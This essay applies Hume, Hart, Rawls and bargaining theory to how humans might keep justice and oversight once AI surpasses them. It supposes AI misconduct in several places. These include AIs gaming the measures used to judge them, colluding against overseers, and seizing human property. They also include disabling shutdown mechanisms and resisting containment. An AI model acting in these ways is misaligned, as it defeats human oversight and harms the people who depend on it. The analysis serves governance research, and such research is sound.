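In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice wouldn't apply. They could have no property, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Hume wouldn't call this relationship a society, which "supposes a degree of equality". Long after parity ends, humans might be in these creatures' position.

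*Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) explains that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart bases a "minimum content of natural law" on truisms about people and the world. One of them, in *The Concept of Law*, is approximate equality. People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone therefore benefits from a system of mutual restraint. Hart thought inequality between states was one reason international law works so differently from law within a country. A population of AIs could run without sleeping and would need no human help once it was independent, so neither of Hart's limits would apply to it.

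John Rawls made rough equality one of the "circumstances of justice", the conditions in which people need rules of justice and can follow them. As *A Theory of Justice* describes these conditions, people live close together, have conflicting aims, face moderate scarcity, and have abilities similar enough that no one can dominate the others.

Many philosophers find the equality condition objectionable, because justice seems to matter most when the strong can exploit the weak. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, agrees with this criticism but thinks it rests on a misreading of Hume. Many animals are as strong as humans, yet Hume says we aren't in a society with them. Hume also thinks justice would have no place among people who could each meet all their own needs. Cruise concludes that justice applies when two sides are interdependent, meaning that both can benefit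 from cooperating and can hold each other to shared rules.

On Cruise's reading of Hume, justice between humans and AIs could survive a large difference in ability as long as each side needed the other. But an AI that could do everything for itself would need nothing from humans, though they might depend on it completely. Hume would then expect it to treat them kindly, but would not hold it to rules of justice.

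The weak might still benefit from rules that the strong made for themselves. In *Hume on Resentment*, Baier (1980) points out that children can have legal rights even though they don't make laws. On the most charitable reading, Hume means only that powerless people can't depend on such protection. Hume also thinks that men could keep women in subjection everywhere if they united, but that women commonly "break the confederacy" and share in men's rights. Humans might likewise find allies among AIs with different goals.

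The philosophical dispute can't settle how AIs will behave, since an AI might know that it owed humans justice and not care. The dispute matters more if developers build AIs that want to act justly. An AI that took the equality condition literally might conclude that it owed humans kindness but didn't have to respect their property. One that thought justice should protect the weak would have a reason to keep its agreements after humans could no longer enforce them.

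### Oversight by less capable minds

Even if AIs wanted to obey laws humans had made, humans would need some way to check that they did. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of good government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. In Rost's example, a superintelligent system has limited authority under a constitution and at least tries to do its job, but several safeguards still fail.

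A central bank is accountable because it publishes its minutes, answers questions from the legislature and can have its leaders replaced. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work, because legislators and their staff can judge for themselves whether the bank is doing well. With a far more capable AI, all three would depend on judgements that the overseers couldn't make, so they could all fail together. Suppose each check misses a fifth of abuses. Fewer than one abuse in a hundred would escape all three if the checks failed independently, but as many as one in five could if they failed for the same reason.

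Rost also considers non-domination, the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people aren't free if somebody has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. People dominated by an institution can normally limit its mandate or replace its officials, but changing the institution doesn't remove domination that comes from a gap in ability. People could be prosperous under a benevolent AI and still lack this kind of freedom.

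People can sometimes judge results without understanding how an expert reached them. A patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning can often tell whether a treatment worked. Rost suggests giving AIs authority only where people can judge the outcome, and having several AIs check one another. These safeguards are sensible but don't fully replace human understanding. An AI that knew how people measured its success could learn to improve the measurement instead of the outcome, and AIs that checked one another might share faults or cooperate against their overseers.

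### Laws that AIs need among themselves

The economist Robin Hanson would rather rely on shared law than shared values. He compares the problem to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care most about whether the people there respect their property. If AIs kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, humans could live on their investments, however strange the AIs' goals were.

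Agreements made at parity might outlast it even if AIs don't care about people. AIs with different goals would need contracts, courts and property to deal with one another. If some of them seized everything humans owned, the others might wonder whether their own property would be taken next.

Let $h$ be humans' share of all wealth, $\pi$ the chance that seizing it would undermine property rights among AIs, and $L$ the fraction of their own wealth that AIs would lose if it did. Self-interested AIs should leave human property alone if

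$$\pi L(1-h) > h.$$

Suppose seizing human property could cause a breakdown that would cost AIs a fifth of their wealth. If humans owned 10 percent of everything, AIs would need to see at least a 56 percent chance of a breakdown to be deterred. If humans owned 1 percent, a chance of just over 5 percent would be enough. Human property might therefore become safer as the AI economy outgrew it, because AIs would have less to gain from seizing it relative to what they risked.

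The weak point is $\pi$. Hume notes that Europeans threw off "all restraints of justice" in their treatment of Native Americans, and that many nations denied women any property. Those societies still upheld property rights among the people they chose to include. If AIs could exclude humans just as clearly, they could take human property with little risk to their own.

Joint ownership would make human property harder to separate from AI property. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies and used the same banks and courts, an attack on human property would disrupt AI property too. Humans would also need protection from lawful losses, such as a tax that fell only on them. Because AIs could set up separate institutions later, humans would have to establish these shared companies and institutions while AIs still wanted access to human markets.

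After parity, AIs would probably run the courts and police. Mohseni argues that this only moves the alignment question to whoever enforces the law, who must care about humans or be constrained to act as if they did. This reply understates Hanson's argument, because an enforcer might protect humans to preserve order among AIs. In Mohseni's model, that order would count as something AI could lose in a conflict with humans, and the prospect of such losses is the one kind of leverage that can outlast AI's need for people.

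### Commitments that take effect early

Humans wouldn't have to trust a promise about the future if AIs gave up some power now. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. In traditional European diplomacy, states that gained territory were supposed to let their rivals make compensating gains. AIs could similarly accept lasting human control over chip production, or help build a data-centre shutdown mechanism that they couldn't later disable.

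Powell finds the same commitment problem in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of democratic transitions. There, an elite threatened with revolution can't credibly promise to share its wealth later, because the threat will pass, so it extends the vote instead. This gives poorer citizens a continuing say over taxes and spending. The equivalent for humans would be a lasting veto over certain decisions, and the means to defend it, rather than a promised income. Votes alone would help less, since AIs could ignore the result once they were strong enough.

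Concessions to AIs could put them in a stronger position to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Letting AIs own and run data centres might be a concession of this kind. Fearon found that rivals can avoid war if they make concessions in small steps that each change the balance of power only slightly. This is a good argument for extending AIs' rights and property gradually, but parity might not last long enough to do so.

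Constitutional limits also need someone to uphold them. Rome gave its dictators almost complete power in an emergency, but for no more than six months. Rost cites Cincinnatus, who took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. This worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans and lived among people who could punish him for staying in office. A time limit on an AI's authority would depend on similar pressure. Mohseni points out that a commitment device would have to bind a party that might later outthink its enforcers. The device's terms would also reflect the balance of power when the two sides agreed to them, so humans would get worse terms and a weaker guarantee if they waited.

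### Goals as a form of commitment

Developers could make outside enforcement unnecessary by training AIs to want to keep their agreements. In Mohseni's two-period model, a sufficiently aligned AI doesn't have to promise anything, because it would choose to leave humans at least as well off as a halt would. In the model's example, if the later AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, its alignment has to be about 0.995 for this to hold.

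Training might produce an AI that cares about a measurable substitute for human welfare. Let $\psi$ be how closely the substitute follows the real thing. An AI with alignment $\alpha$ then behaves as if its alignment were

$$\frac{\alpha\psi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\psi}.$$

An AI with an alignment of 0.996 would pass the threshold in the example. If only half of what it cared about was real human welfare, its effective alignment would fall to 0.992, and humans who knew this would halt. These figures depend on the model's units and on the AI's goals being insatiable, but they show why a small flaw in training could matter.

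One well-aligned AI wouldn't be enough to protect the human share if others also held resources. Mohseni treats care for humans as a public good, so once one AI supports humans, the others that care about them benefit without contributing. An AI therefore gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, the generous ones fall behind. The human share then drops to the pre-AI standard or below if even one AI with resources isn't aligned enough.

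Selection could also undo good training. Mohseni simulates a transition from dependent to independent AI. With a fixed mix of AIs, average human welfare falls below its pre-AI level three quarters of the way through the transition, but if misaligned variants spread quickly, it falls below that level less than a third of the way through.

Developers can enforce trained goals as long as they can test, retrain and retire AIs. After that, each AI has to preserve its own goals and pass them on to its successors. A goal of keeping specific agreements might be easier to test than a goal of caring about humanity, because an agreement has definite terms. But an AI that kept only the exact terms could look for loopholes, and developers would have to predict which terms would matter in a world they had never seen.

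### What integration, containment and tools need in advance

Plans for living with more capable AI differ in what humans must do before it surpasses them. Integration gives AIs a place in shared institutions. Containment allows for AIs with their own goals but limits what they can do. Restricting AI to tools means building systems that carry out human instructions and have no independent goals.

| Strategy | What humans need in place before AI pulls ahead | Who upholds it afterwards |
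|---|---|---|
| Integration | Joint ownership, common courts and AIs that want to keep agreements | Mostly AIs |
| Containment | Reliable monitoring, shutdown systems and international enforcement | Humans and any AIs they can trust |
| Tools | A way to detect independent goals, and limits on the people who control AI | Those people, and whoever can hold them to account |

A short period of parity would hurt integration most, because humans and AIs would have little time to build trust, mix their property and find out whether AIs kept agreements that no longer suited them. Integration could still work if AIs were well aligned or needed human institutions for their own purposes. But a mistake would be difficult to reverse, because AIs with property and legal rights would be better able to resist.

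Containment doesn't rely on promises from AIs, so it is no less safe if parity is short. But humans have to be ready before parity begins, and legal caps on capability need constant enforcement afterwards. Humans also have to avoid becoming so dependent on AI that shutting it down would ruin them. The enforcers could become dangerous too. Hume makes a similar objection to enforcing equal wealth. He argued that differences in skill and effort would soon break the equality, and that an authority strong enough to prevent every new inequality would soon become a tyranny.

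Humans would not need to bargain with AIs that remained tools. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects even very intelligent AIs to stay subservient because humans will set their goals. If LeCun is right, everyone else would still have to bargain with the people who controlled the AIs. Mohseni points to evidence that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on their taxes. A government that could replace its workers, soldiers and officials with AI would depend on its citizens even less. People would therefore need to spread control of AI and strengthen democratic checks while governments and companies still needed their work.

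Starting with tools or containment and moving to integration later would be easier than the reverse, which is a strong reason to delay integration until people understand AIs' goals much better. But containing AIs that already have their own goals could give them a reason to resist. Promising them rights later might not reassure them, because humans, like AIs, would have trouble committing to keep such a promise. Using AIs only as tools would avoid this problem only if developers could tell whether a system had acquired unintended goals.
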